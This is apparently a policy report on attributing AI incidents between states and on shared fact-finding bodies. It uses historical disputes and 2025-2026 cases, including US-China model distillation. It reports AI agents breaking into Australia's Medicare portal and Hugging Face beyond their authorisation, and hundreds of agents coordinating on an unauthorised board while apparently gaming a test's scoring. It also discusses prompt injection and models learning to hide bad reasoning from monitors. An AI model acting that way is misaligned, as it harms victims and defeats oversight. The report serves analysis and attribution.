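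Like the last paragraph of the Dogger Bank report, the letter could be read by each government in the way that suited its public. Unlike with the report, nobody had to establish what had happened first. An inquiry might have made agreement harder, since a finding against either pilot would have removed that ambiguity. Neither side had much reason to want one. China was holding a plane full of secret American equipment, and the United States would hardly have welcomed foreign investigators on board. Other interests, including China's approaching entry to the World Trade Organization, also favoured a quick end to the crisis.

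In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. It set up a hotline and a regular dialogue between ministers, but it appointed no one to check whether either side kept the promise.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that network intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption within them. Some groups may also have become better at avoiding detection, which would make the fall look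 larger than it was.

The decline in Chinese hacking did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies. US officials said that China had broken its promise, which China denied. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping the United States satisfied. The agreement probably prolonged a decline that exposure, threatened sanctions and changes inside China had started. Because the two governments had no agreed way to check, neither could show the other when the decline had ended or who had ended it.

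### Which conditions mattered

The table adds the INF dispute to the six cases, because it is the clearest failure of a consultative body.

| Dispute | What the body could do | Evidence the two sides shared | Did both want a settlement? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904–05 | Find facts and assign blame | Testimony and ship damage | Yes | Settled in four months |
| Incidents at sea, from 1972 | Discuss complaints every year | Little, but the culprit was usually obvious | Mostly | Some harassment stopped |
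| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | Discuss in private | A visible building | Only towards the end | Settled after six years |
| INF missile, 2013–19 | Discuss in private | Almost none | Doubtful | Treaty ended |
| Chemical attacks in Syria, from 2015 | Name the culprit | None that Assad's government accepted | No | Findings rejected |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | No body investigated | Little; China held the plane | Yes | Crew freed, blame left open |
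| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Ministers could discuss complaints | Almost none | For a time | Intrusions fell, then returned |

Governments' wish to settle comes closest to explaining the whole list. It is also the easiest condition to infer in hindsight, because governments that settled seem to have wanted to. But some evidence of whether they wanted to settle predates the outcomes. Newspapers reported a belief in Russia that Britain wanted to avoid war months before the Dogger Bank findings. Russia made its support for the Syrian investigators conditional on their results before it knew what those results were.

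The bodies' formal powers made little visible difference. The Security Council had more authority than any other institution that set up these bodies, yet its investigators were the easiest to stop because one member could end their work. The OPCW team could not compel anyone, and it has outlasted the government it investigated. A mandate that no single government can cancel may help an inquiry more than strong formal powers when its findings are likely to displease a powerful state.

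Confidentiality helped governments settle small problems and back down. Soviet officials could admit things over lunch that they denied in public. But the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was also very public, and the visit by members of Congress helped because outsiders could see the radar for themselves. Private talks seem to have been most useful when both governments had the evidence under discussion.

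Physical evidence limited what a state could plausibly claim. Soviet negotiators eventually had to concede in the commission that the radar would be poor at tracking satellites. But as the Syrian case shows, such evidence did not force a state to admit anything.

In most of the disputes that ended well, nobody seriously doubted which state was involved. Britain knew whose ships had fired, and the Americans knew whose radar it was. Blame was disputed in the cases of the Syrian attacks and commercial hacking, where the institutions achieved little that lasted compared with the other cases. This suggests that an AI inquiry may not be most useful when attribution is hardest, but the evidence is weak because Syria also had a veto-holding ally and the 2015 hacking agreement created no investigators.

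The seven disputes in the table are too few to separate the effects of five yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 32 ways. Famous cases are also a selected sample, with the same bias as the statistics on organisations. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists only five reports of the Dogger Bank type between 1905 and 1962, although states had many more incidents at sea. Governments presumably refused inquiries that they expected to hurt them, and few people study disputes in which no inquiry took place. Secrecy could bias the record the other way, because some of a consultative body's successes may never become public.

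### What would be different with AI

Evidence of an AI incident would be easier to alter than the physical evidence in these earlier disputes. Satellites could photograph the Krasnoyarsk radar year after year, and a forger would have had to fake the corrosion inside the Kafr Zeita cylinder. An AI agent's instructions and actions survive mainly as logs, which the operator can edit, delete or never keep. If both governments received copies within hours, neither could change them later without the other noticing, but the operator could still have changed them first. An intelligence service that had traced an AI intrusion might also keep its best evidence secret, as the accuser did in the INF dispute.

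AI disputes also differ from missile disputes in who owns the technology. Soviet and American commissioners could speak for their countries' missiles because the missiles belonged to their governments. In an AI dispute, companies hold much of the evidence, and a government may learn what happened only from a company's lawyers. The trawlers in 1904 were also privately owned, but their crews were victims and had good reason to testify. A company whose AI agent had broken into a foreign hospital's systems would have less reason to do so. An incident line connecting only governments would not help unless companies had to report incidents to those governments.

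Speed may be the hardest problem. The Dogger Bank commissioners reported four months after the shooting, which was quick for these cases, while the United States bombed Syria within days of each attack. AI agents can do serious damage in hours. To reduce escalation, an inquiry has to give the victim's government a reason to wait before it retaliates. The promise of an inquiry may have done that in 1904, months before the commissioners reported, and it helped that the Russian squadron had stopped shooting. A government whose networks are still under attack would find it much harder to wait.

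## Intrusions by AI systems across borders in 2025 and 2026

Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal only after almost three months, so it never had to decide whether to wait before responding. The Australian government treated the breach as the company's failure rather than the US government's. When hackers used an Anthropic model in 2025, the company blamed the Chinese government, and China denied it. Neither case came close to the use of force, but the two sides agreed about what had happened only in the Australian case.

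A full attribution has to answer four questions, and the evidence for each tends to be in a different place.

| Question | Where the best evidence usually is |
|---|---|
| Which AI system acted? | The developer's logs and traces on the victim's network |
| Who operated it? | The developer's account records |
| Did anyone order the act? | The operator's instructions and the agent's record of its work |
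| Is a state responsible in law? | Government files, contracts and intelligence |

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a victim can see what an agent did to its systems, but usually can't tell which company's model the agent was using or which customer was paying for it. The company has those records but doesn't know that one of its millions of sessions has harmed someone.

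Finding the operator of an AI agent may not reveal who gave the order. An agent can read a web page or email that contains hidden instructions and follow them as if they came from its user, which is known as prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sends a user's private information to a stranger after a prompt injection. Tracing such an agent would lead investigators to an operator who was also a victim of the attack.

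### When a state answers for an AI system

Legal analysis usually starts with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its armed forces and intelligence services. It is generally responsible for what private people do only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

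The International Court of Justice has applied this test strictly. In the 1980s the United States funded, trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court ruled in 1986 that this help did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the United States did not have effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Giving hackers a powerful AI model would be the same kind of help.

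The articles refer to persons, and an AI agent is not a person in law, so the test has to apply to whoever runs it. No international court has decided such a case, but the rules for people suggest how one might:

- If an intelligence service runs an agent that goes further than its officers intended, the state probably still answers for it. States are responsible for officials who exceed their orders, and it would be odd if they could avoid this by using software.
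- If a state hires a company to carry out an intrusion and the company's agent does extra damage, the answer may depend on whether the damage was incidental to the task or clearly outside it.
- If a company runs an agent for its own purposes, its home state does not answer for the intrusion merely because the company is based there.

A finding that an agent acted without orders would therefore clear some governments but not others. It would help Washington much more if the agent belonged to OpenAI than if it belonged to the National Security Agency.

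A state can also be responsible for failing to stop harm that it did not cause. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate another state's rights. It also let Britain rely on indirect evidence, because Albania controlled the area where any direct evidence would have been.

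This duty looks well suited to AI incidents, because a victim could win without proving who gave the order. But the victim would have to show that the other government knew about the operation, and states disagree about whether the duty binds them online. A UN group of government experts listed it as a voluntary norm in 2015, and Britain and Israel have since doubted that it is a binding rule in cyberspace yet. The Tallinn Manual treats the duty as binding, but only for operations with serious consequences.

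The Corfu case also limits what a victim may do to collect evidence. Britain swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission and argued that it needed the mines as evidence. The Court held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. A government that hacked into a foreign AI company to copy its logs could face the same objection.

### The campaign that Anthropic tied to China

Anthropic could answer the questions about the system and the operator better than anyone else, because the hackers were using its model through its accounts. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the company, people chose the targets and stepped in at a few important points in each intrusion, so the agent was acting on human orders.

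The group's link to a state was harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic, which named the group GTG-1002, did not publish the evidence that connected the accounts to the Chinese government. It also left out the targets' names and the technical details, such as server addresses, that security companies normally use to check each other's attributions.

The targets could look for traces on their own networks, and American agencies could compare Anthropic's account with their own intelligence, but neither group could see everything Anthropic saw. China could see the least, so its embassy had few specific claims to answer when it dismissed the charge. The denial is weak evidence of innocence, because a government that had ordered the campaign would probably have said the same.

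Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold details, since hackers who learn how a company identified them can avoid repeating their mistakes. Its account of what the model did is fairly credible, because few companies would invent an embarrassing misuse of their own product. But that argument does not support the claim about Beijing, because being outwitted by a government is less embarrassing than being outwitted by a few criminals.

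A neutral panel could have examined the account records in confidence and reported whether they supported Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have confirmed that people had used Claude to attack the targets. But it would not have had access to any instructions from Chinese officials, so the two sides might still have disagreed about whether those officials ordered the attacks, which mattered most to them. A panel examining China's charge that the US National Security Agency attacked its national time centre, which concerns hacking in general rather than AI, would likewise lack access to any instructions from American officials.

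AI also makes the size of a campaign a less useful clue to who is behind it. An attack on some 30 organisations used to suggest that a state was responsible, because few others could employ enough skilled hackers. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. If one person can do that, investigators need better evidence before they blame a government for a large intrusion.

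Shared institutions may have many more cases to judge. The online catalogue Malpedia lists 37 code names like GTG-1002 under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Some of these groups may have no connection to any state, but for now the company that owns the logs often decides which ones do.

### An American agent in an Australian health portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

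| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

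OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing past training after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It told Australia four weeks later, by emailing an address that Services Australia kept for tip-offs from the public.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone and had learned that it was better "to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported that by then OpenAI had started monitoring its agents in real time during training, which allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales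 about another hack within 48 hours.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). This was a protest, the mildest step on the escalation ladder, and he directed it at a company. The review his government ordered was also mostly about Australia. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet say it covers the government's own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident.

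Several things made restraint easy. OpenAI had volunteered that the agent belonged to it and that nobody had told it to break in. People tend to believe a confession more readily than a denial, because a confession does the speaker some harm. The damage was also small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Albanese described the hack as minor. The US government also had no obvious reason to steal medical statistics from an ally.

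Australia could also respond without confronting the United States. It called OpenAI before a parliamentary committee, and in November it announced a new AI regulator that could impose large penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that AI companies would have to disclose breaches by their agents. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" such a duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI does business in Australia and wants to keep doing so, which gives the government some power over it. A government has fewer ways to punish a foreign company that does no business in its country, so it may be quicker to blame the company's home state.

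The Australian government also had a self-interested reason for restraint. It wanted American AI companies to invest in the country, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The police had not opened an investigation either, and they told parliament this was because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

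None of this required a shared institution. Australia and the United States have an alliance and close intelligence ties, but the warning still arrived in a public inbox, where it sat for a day and a half. The case is weak evidence that states can stay calm about AI incidents without a common body to judge them, because a small breach that an ally's company then admits is about the easiest case to handle.

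The legal duty from the Corfu case would probably not have helped Australia. OpenAI itself did not record the breach until August, so it would be hard to show that the American government knew about it while it was happening. The harm may also have been too slight. Australia could have asked Washington to make its companies be more careful, but as a political request rather than a legal claim.

The case could have become more serious if Services Australia had found the intrusion before OpenAI wrote to it. The government's cyber agency said in its annual report that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had recently targeted Australia or its allies (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*). Officials might well have mistaken an unexplained intruder in a government health system for one of these hackers. Only OpenAI had the records that could correct this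 mistake, and for about the first seven weeks it apparently didn't know it had them.

If a Chinese company had sent the same email, the Australian government would have had to consider whether the claimed accident was a cover story, and would have wanted someone it trusted to confirm that the agent's instructions were genuine. Such a case may already exist, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

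### What the Hugging Face logs settled

The break-in of July 2026 was not a dispute between states, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, but it shows how much a victim can fail to learn on its own. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agents had done. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its tests. Chocron and colleagues note that nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face could not tell from the traffic which AI company to call.

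The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. This took the company about a week, even though it was looking at the right test.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

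Hundreds of coordinated intruders could have looked to Hugging Face like a state's hacking unit. Nothing on its servers would have shown that the intruders were trying to understand a test score. The developer's records established which system had acted and who ran it, and gave good evidence that no person had ordered the attack.

Ezell and colleagues say that investigators of such incidents need logs of the agent's activity, including its instructions and written reasoning, as well as documents about how the developer built and trained it, access to the system itself, and details of the tools it could use. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain this material, because companies contribute to them voluntarily and much of the material is sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep these records and give them to investigators on request.

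Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and others, who found that a model can learn to hide bad behaviour if its developer penalises it for reasoning about that behaviour. The written reasoning in an agent's logs might then contain no sign of a plan it had carried out. An outside reviewer can check whether the records make sense, but will find it much harder to tell whether the developer has left any out.

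If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have asked Washington about the attack on 16 July. American officials could have replied honestly that they knew nothing about it. Four days later, they would have had to admit that an American company's agents were responsible, and Beijing might have decided the first answer was a lie. Governments that discuss AI incidents will sometimes have to give provisional answers, and the other side has to accept that an answer can change without anyone having lied.

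Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian parliament that it had found no breaches of Australian government websites.

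OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on such a search, using its own models and around 7,000 specialised processors to review about 50 petabytes of data. A small company could not do this, and a foreign victim could not reasonably demand it after every suspicious login.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that requires fewer resources. An authority, such as a police force, places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it and notes the time. It then asks AI companies to search their logs from around that time for the marker. A company that finds it can identify the session and the account that paid for it without showing anyone its other customers' data.

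The marker can be as simple as an unusual reference code. In tests with conversations and hacking exercises, the researchers recovered every code they had planted. The method works well if the operator isn't hiding, as in an accident, but an operator who expects to be traced can remove anything that looks like a code before the model sees it.

For those operators, the researchers combined ordinary features, such as the tone of a message or the style and layout of a web page. Only the authority and the AI companies know which features to look for. The agent needs the information in these features to do its work, so removing too much of it should make the agent less effective. The table shows how often the method worked when the researchers planted five features at a time.

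| Test | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording had little effect except in conversations. Targeted rewriting by an operator who knew all the features the authority might choose from defeated the method in most conversations, but less often in the hacking exercises. In separate runs of those exercises, targeted rewriting also cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with one set of markers and from 31% to 9% with another.

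The last column matters most to a government considering an accusation. If 10,000 sessions were active when the agent read the marker, an error rate of 3.6% would produce about 360 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting for conversations reduced the error rate to 0.2%, which would still leave about 20 false matches, and the method then found only 79% of marked sessions.

Planting a second, different set of markers could narrow the list quickly. If the errors were independent, each of those 20 sessions would have only a 0.2% chance of matching again by chance, so almost certainly no false matches would remain. The right session would match both times in about 62% of cases. But the agent would have to come back and read the second set, and sessions that resemble the marked one might produce the same error twice. Chocron and colleagues treat a match as a candidate for investigation,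 which seems right, and a match would be a poor basis for a countermeasure.

The results may also look better than they would in practice. The researchers tested for false matches on only 150 sessions in the hacking exercises. In both the exercises and the web tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made the markers easier to find. The agent in the exercises ran on a fairly small model and attacked practice websites that the researchers had built.

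For disputes between states, the bigger limitation is that the method works only if the AI company is honest and the agent runs on that company's servers. A state's hackers could download an open model and run it on their own machines, where no company would have logs to search. Failing to find a match would therefore be weak evidence that no state was involved. A match would identify an account, which the hackers might have opened under a false name, but not who gave the order.

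The method is better suited to incidents like the Medicare breach. Nobody in Australia noticed the agent while it was active, so nobody could have planted a new marker for it to read. But the researchers point out that any long, unusual passage the agent has read can serve as a marker. If Services Australia had later discovered that someone had copied its files on 19 June, it could have asked the main AI companies to search their logs from that morning for passages from those files. OpenAI might have had an answer within days if it had kept the logs and was willing to search them.

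Australia could reasonably expect OpenAI to cooperate, but it would have less reason to expect that from a Chinese company. A Chinese agency would have little reason to expect it from OpenAI. Either government might also forbid its companies to answer, since a request to search for a passage reveals what the victim lost and roughly when.

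## The dispute between the United States and China over copied models

American AI companies do not need a foreign government's permission to search their own logs for customers who are copying their models. Several have done so and accused Chinese rivals of copying. But outsiders cannot see those logs, and the United States and China have no shared body that could inspect them.

### From company complaints to government charges

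According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated DeepSeek, among other companies. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attacks. Lawfare reported that Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and that Google described one attack of 100,000 queries.

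The White House joined in on 23 April. Its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing the copiers of "exploiting American expertise and innovation", which ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes. China's embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The State Department then told American diplomats around the world to raise the matter with their hosts, according to TechRadar.

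In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which stunned the American industry. A senior White House official said that Moonshot had built it by covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported a second charge, that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and noted that Nvidia's head disagreed with the official. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that where distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to supply firms on the Entity List.

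China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July by accusing many American companies of distilling Chinese models. It called the American accusations "typical acts of artificial intelligence hegemonism", as translated in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. According to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry also said that the leading Chinese and American models had been released close together, apparently to suggest that the Chinese ones could not simply be copies.

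The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed American charge on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies also said that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, and that Beijing tacitly encouraged distillation but did not direct it.

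China rejected the advisory the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned any of the six over distillation, so China has had no occasion to carry out that threat.

Meanwhile, the companies continued the dispute. In September Anthropic reported almost 200 million suspect exchanges with Claude, about twelve times its February figure, though it may have counted over a longer period or detected a larger share of them. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of Reuters reporting, gives the September figure. It also cites a source who said that Moonshot was struggling to access OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and had begun to distil Google's and Meta's. OpenAI said it had disrupted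 an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. It linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot had already denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture.

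### How a company detects distillation

A single question looks the same whether a customer wants the answer or wants to train a model on it. Companies therefore look for patterns across many questions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies recommended watching for, which include:

- use around the clock with no idle periods
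- new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage
- groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way
- sudden changes in the data that identify a user

An honest business that runs automated software might show some of these signs too, so they justify suspicion but do not prove much alone.

A careful copier can also make each account look ordinary. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. Spread evenly over 100 days, that would be light use, at fewer than seven a day. Investigators would have to notice that the accounts were connected. The agencies say Chinese companies make this harder by using "transfer stations", resellers that pass on requests and hide which country they came from. If two rival developers used the same reseller, an American company could count the requests correctly and still blame the wrong developer.

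Counting queries also misses small-scale copying. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic's February count of exchanges was about 3,200 times the number of o1 answers they selected.

Investigators can also test the suspected copy with prompts. If it repeats Claude's odd phrases or mistakes, its developer may have trained it on Claude's output. But people post a lot of Claude's writing online, so a developer who trains on web pages will include some of it unintentionally.

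Planted answers would be better evidence. Suppose Anthropic gave 20 unusual but harmless answers only to suspicious accounts, and an unrelated model had a 5% chance of giving each one by coincidence. That model would have about a 0.3% chance of giving five or more. A rival's model that gave ten would almost certainly have been trained on them. This would not show whether the rival had collected the answers itself or bought them. The rival might also filter them out, since the agencies say that Chinese companies check the quality of answers to spot this kind of defence.

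A company can act on much weaker evidence than a government needs. The agencies suggested that providers vary their answers to suspected copiers or quietly switch them to a less capable model. If the suspicion is wrong, a customer gets worse answers than it paid for and may never find out why. Such a mistake does the company little harm, so it has reason to act even when it is far from certain. These defences seem to have worked against at least one Chinese developer. Z.AI missed its new flagship model's November release date partly because American safeguards had improved, according to one of the anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

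### What each side could prove

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, objected that the American agencies had "provided no evidence". *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) criticized China's foreign ministry for answering none of the allegations about individual companies. Both objections have some merit. The agencies made specific claims but could hardly publish customers' account records, so readers had to take much of what they said on trust. Moonshot could have offered to let someone examine its training data, but there is no sign that it did.

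Some of the facts were public. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. This shows that at least some people at Alibaba trained models on the output of American models, but not that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts or worked on the scale the agencies alleged.

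A full inquiry would have to answer several questions, and the evidence is in different hands.

| Question | Who holds the best evidence | Could a fact-finding body answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did accounts collect answers in bulk? | The American company | Yes, if it could see the logs |
| Who was behind the accounts? | The American company, resellers and payment firms | Often, with the resellers' help |
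| Did the answers go into a model? | The Chinese developer | Probably, with access to its training data |
| How much did they improve the model? | The Chinese developer | Only roughly |
| Did Beijing know? | The Chinese government and American intelligence | Probably not |
| Was it theft? | Nobody, because it is not a question of evidence | No |

Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, was only weeks old when the White House accused Moonshot of copying it for Kimi K3, and Anthropic had switched it off for at least part of that time. Moonshot could hardly have built K3's basic abilities from Fable 5. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that efforts to stop distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines what a model can do. A developer could add new material then, quite late in development. Moonshot might therefore have trained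 on Fable 5's answers and still be right that most of K3's improvement came from its architecture.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped China overall. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and data. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without the disputed answers, but only the developer has everything the test requires.

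### Whether it was theft

The American agencies accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". They object to "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation on an industrial scale, which extracts abilities that American companies have restricted and breaks their terms of use. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission for it. The US government also sees industrial-scale distillation as a threat to American technological leadership.

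China's Commerce Ministry describes distillation as a "neutral technical method" that helps developing countries share the benefits of AI. In the translation published by The National Law Review, it accuses Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies' interests and of endorsing "unfair terms" in their user agreements, including broad geographical restrictions. It also says that American companies distil Chinese models extensively and that Washington is therefore applying a double standard. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), an English-language report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays the same charge.

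The charge of double standards is partly fair. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, Engadget reported. But American developers who train on Chinese models often use ones whose makers published the weights and invited others to build on them. Whether that permission matters depends on the licence and on whether a company that sells answers to the public may decide what its customers learn from them, which Beijing and Washington disagree about.

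Suppose a panel with members from both countries confirmed all 16 million exchanges and traced them to the companies Anthropic had accused. China could accept the count and reply that the companies had paid for the answers. The finding might make matters worse, because American politicians could cite it in favour of sanctions while China still denied any wrongdoing. If the panel instead found that a reseller had collected most of the answers for someone else, it could clear a company facing sanctions. A fact-finding body would therefore be most useful to a developer that had been falsely accused.

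The 2015 promise on commercial hacking set a rule but no way to check compliance. The two governments have no agreed rule on distillation, but there are some signs that they could agree on a narrow one. US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended the technique but said it was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft. It made no concrete commitments. Another person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their own regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ended and organised collection began. A rule against opening accounts under false names might be easier to agree on than a rule about what customers may do with a model's answers, since China could accept it without giving up distillation. The Chengdu consultation brought out this possible compromise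 in private, but it did not stop either government from making public accusations the same month.

### Where a company or government could complain

An American AI company could sue for breach of contract in an American court. The court could let the defendant's lawyers examine, in confidence, company logs that the public cannot see. But the company would first have to identify the customer, and a developer that bought answers through a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. If the developer had no property in the United States, winning might not help much, because a Chinese court would have to decide whether to enforce a judgment based on terms that China's Commerce Ministry considers unfair.

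A lawsuit could also be awkward for the American side, because authors, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training models on their work without permission. If a court ruled broadly that training on someone else's output was theft, the ruling might hurt American AI companies as well as Chinese ones.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears complaints between governments about its agreements, one of which requires members to protect trade secrets. The United States would have to show that China had failed to protect them, but proof that Moonshot had copied a model would not be enough. The United States would also have to explain how answers that a company sells to millions of customers can be secret.

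China could bring a WTO complaint if the United States imposed sanctions. It filed one over American chip controls in December 2022. The United States maintains that WTO panels may not second-guess its national security measures. It has also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore stall the ruling by appealing.

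### A clearer wrong

Stolen weights would be easier to judge than distilled answers. Taking weights usually means breaking into a network or bribing an employee, which both countries treat as a crime. The theft would also be easier to prove if investigators could see both models. Two developers who trained separately would not arrive at the same billions of numbers, so a close match would be very hard to explain innocently. The comparison would be harder if the thief kept the model private or trained it much further.

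The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, comes close to the theft of model weights, although he took documents. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology to his personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

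In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. A judge later threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that intent, according to 72news.ru's *США ввели санкции против пяти китайских компаний из-за кражи секретов Google* (2026). Ding received 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. A panel investigating distillation would have less evidence than the court, which had a defendant, his files and his presentations to investors, including one that mentioned China's national AI policies. That evidence was enough to establish who had taken the documents, but prosecutors still failed to prove a link to the Chinese state.

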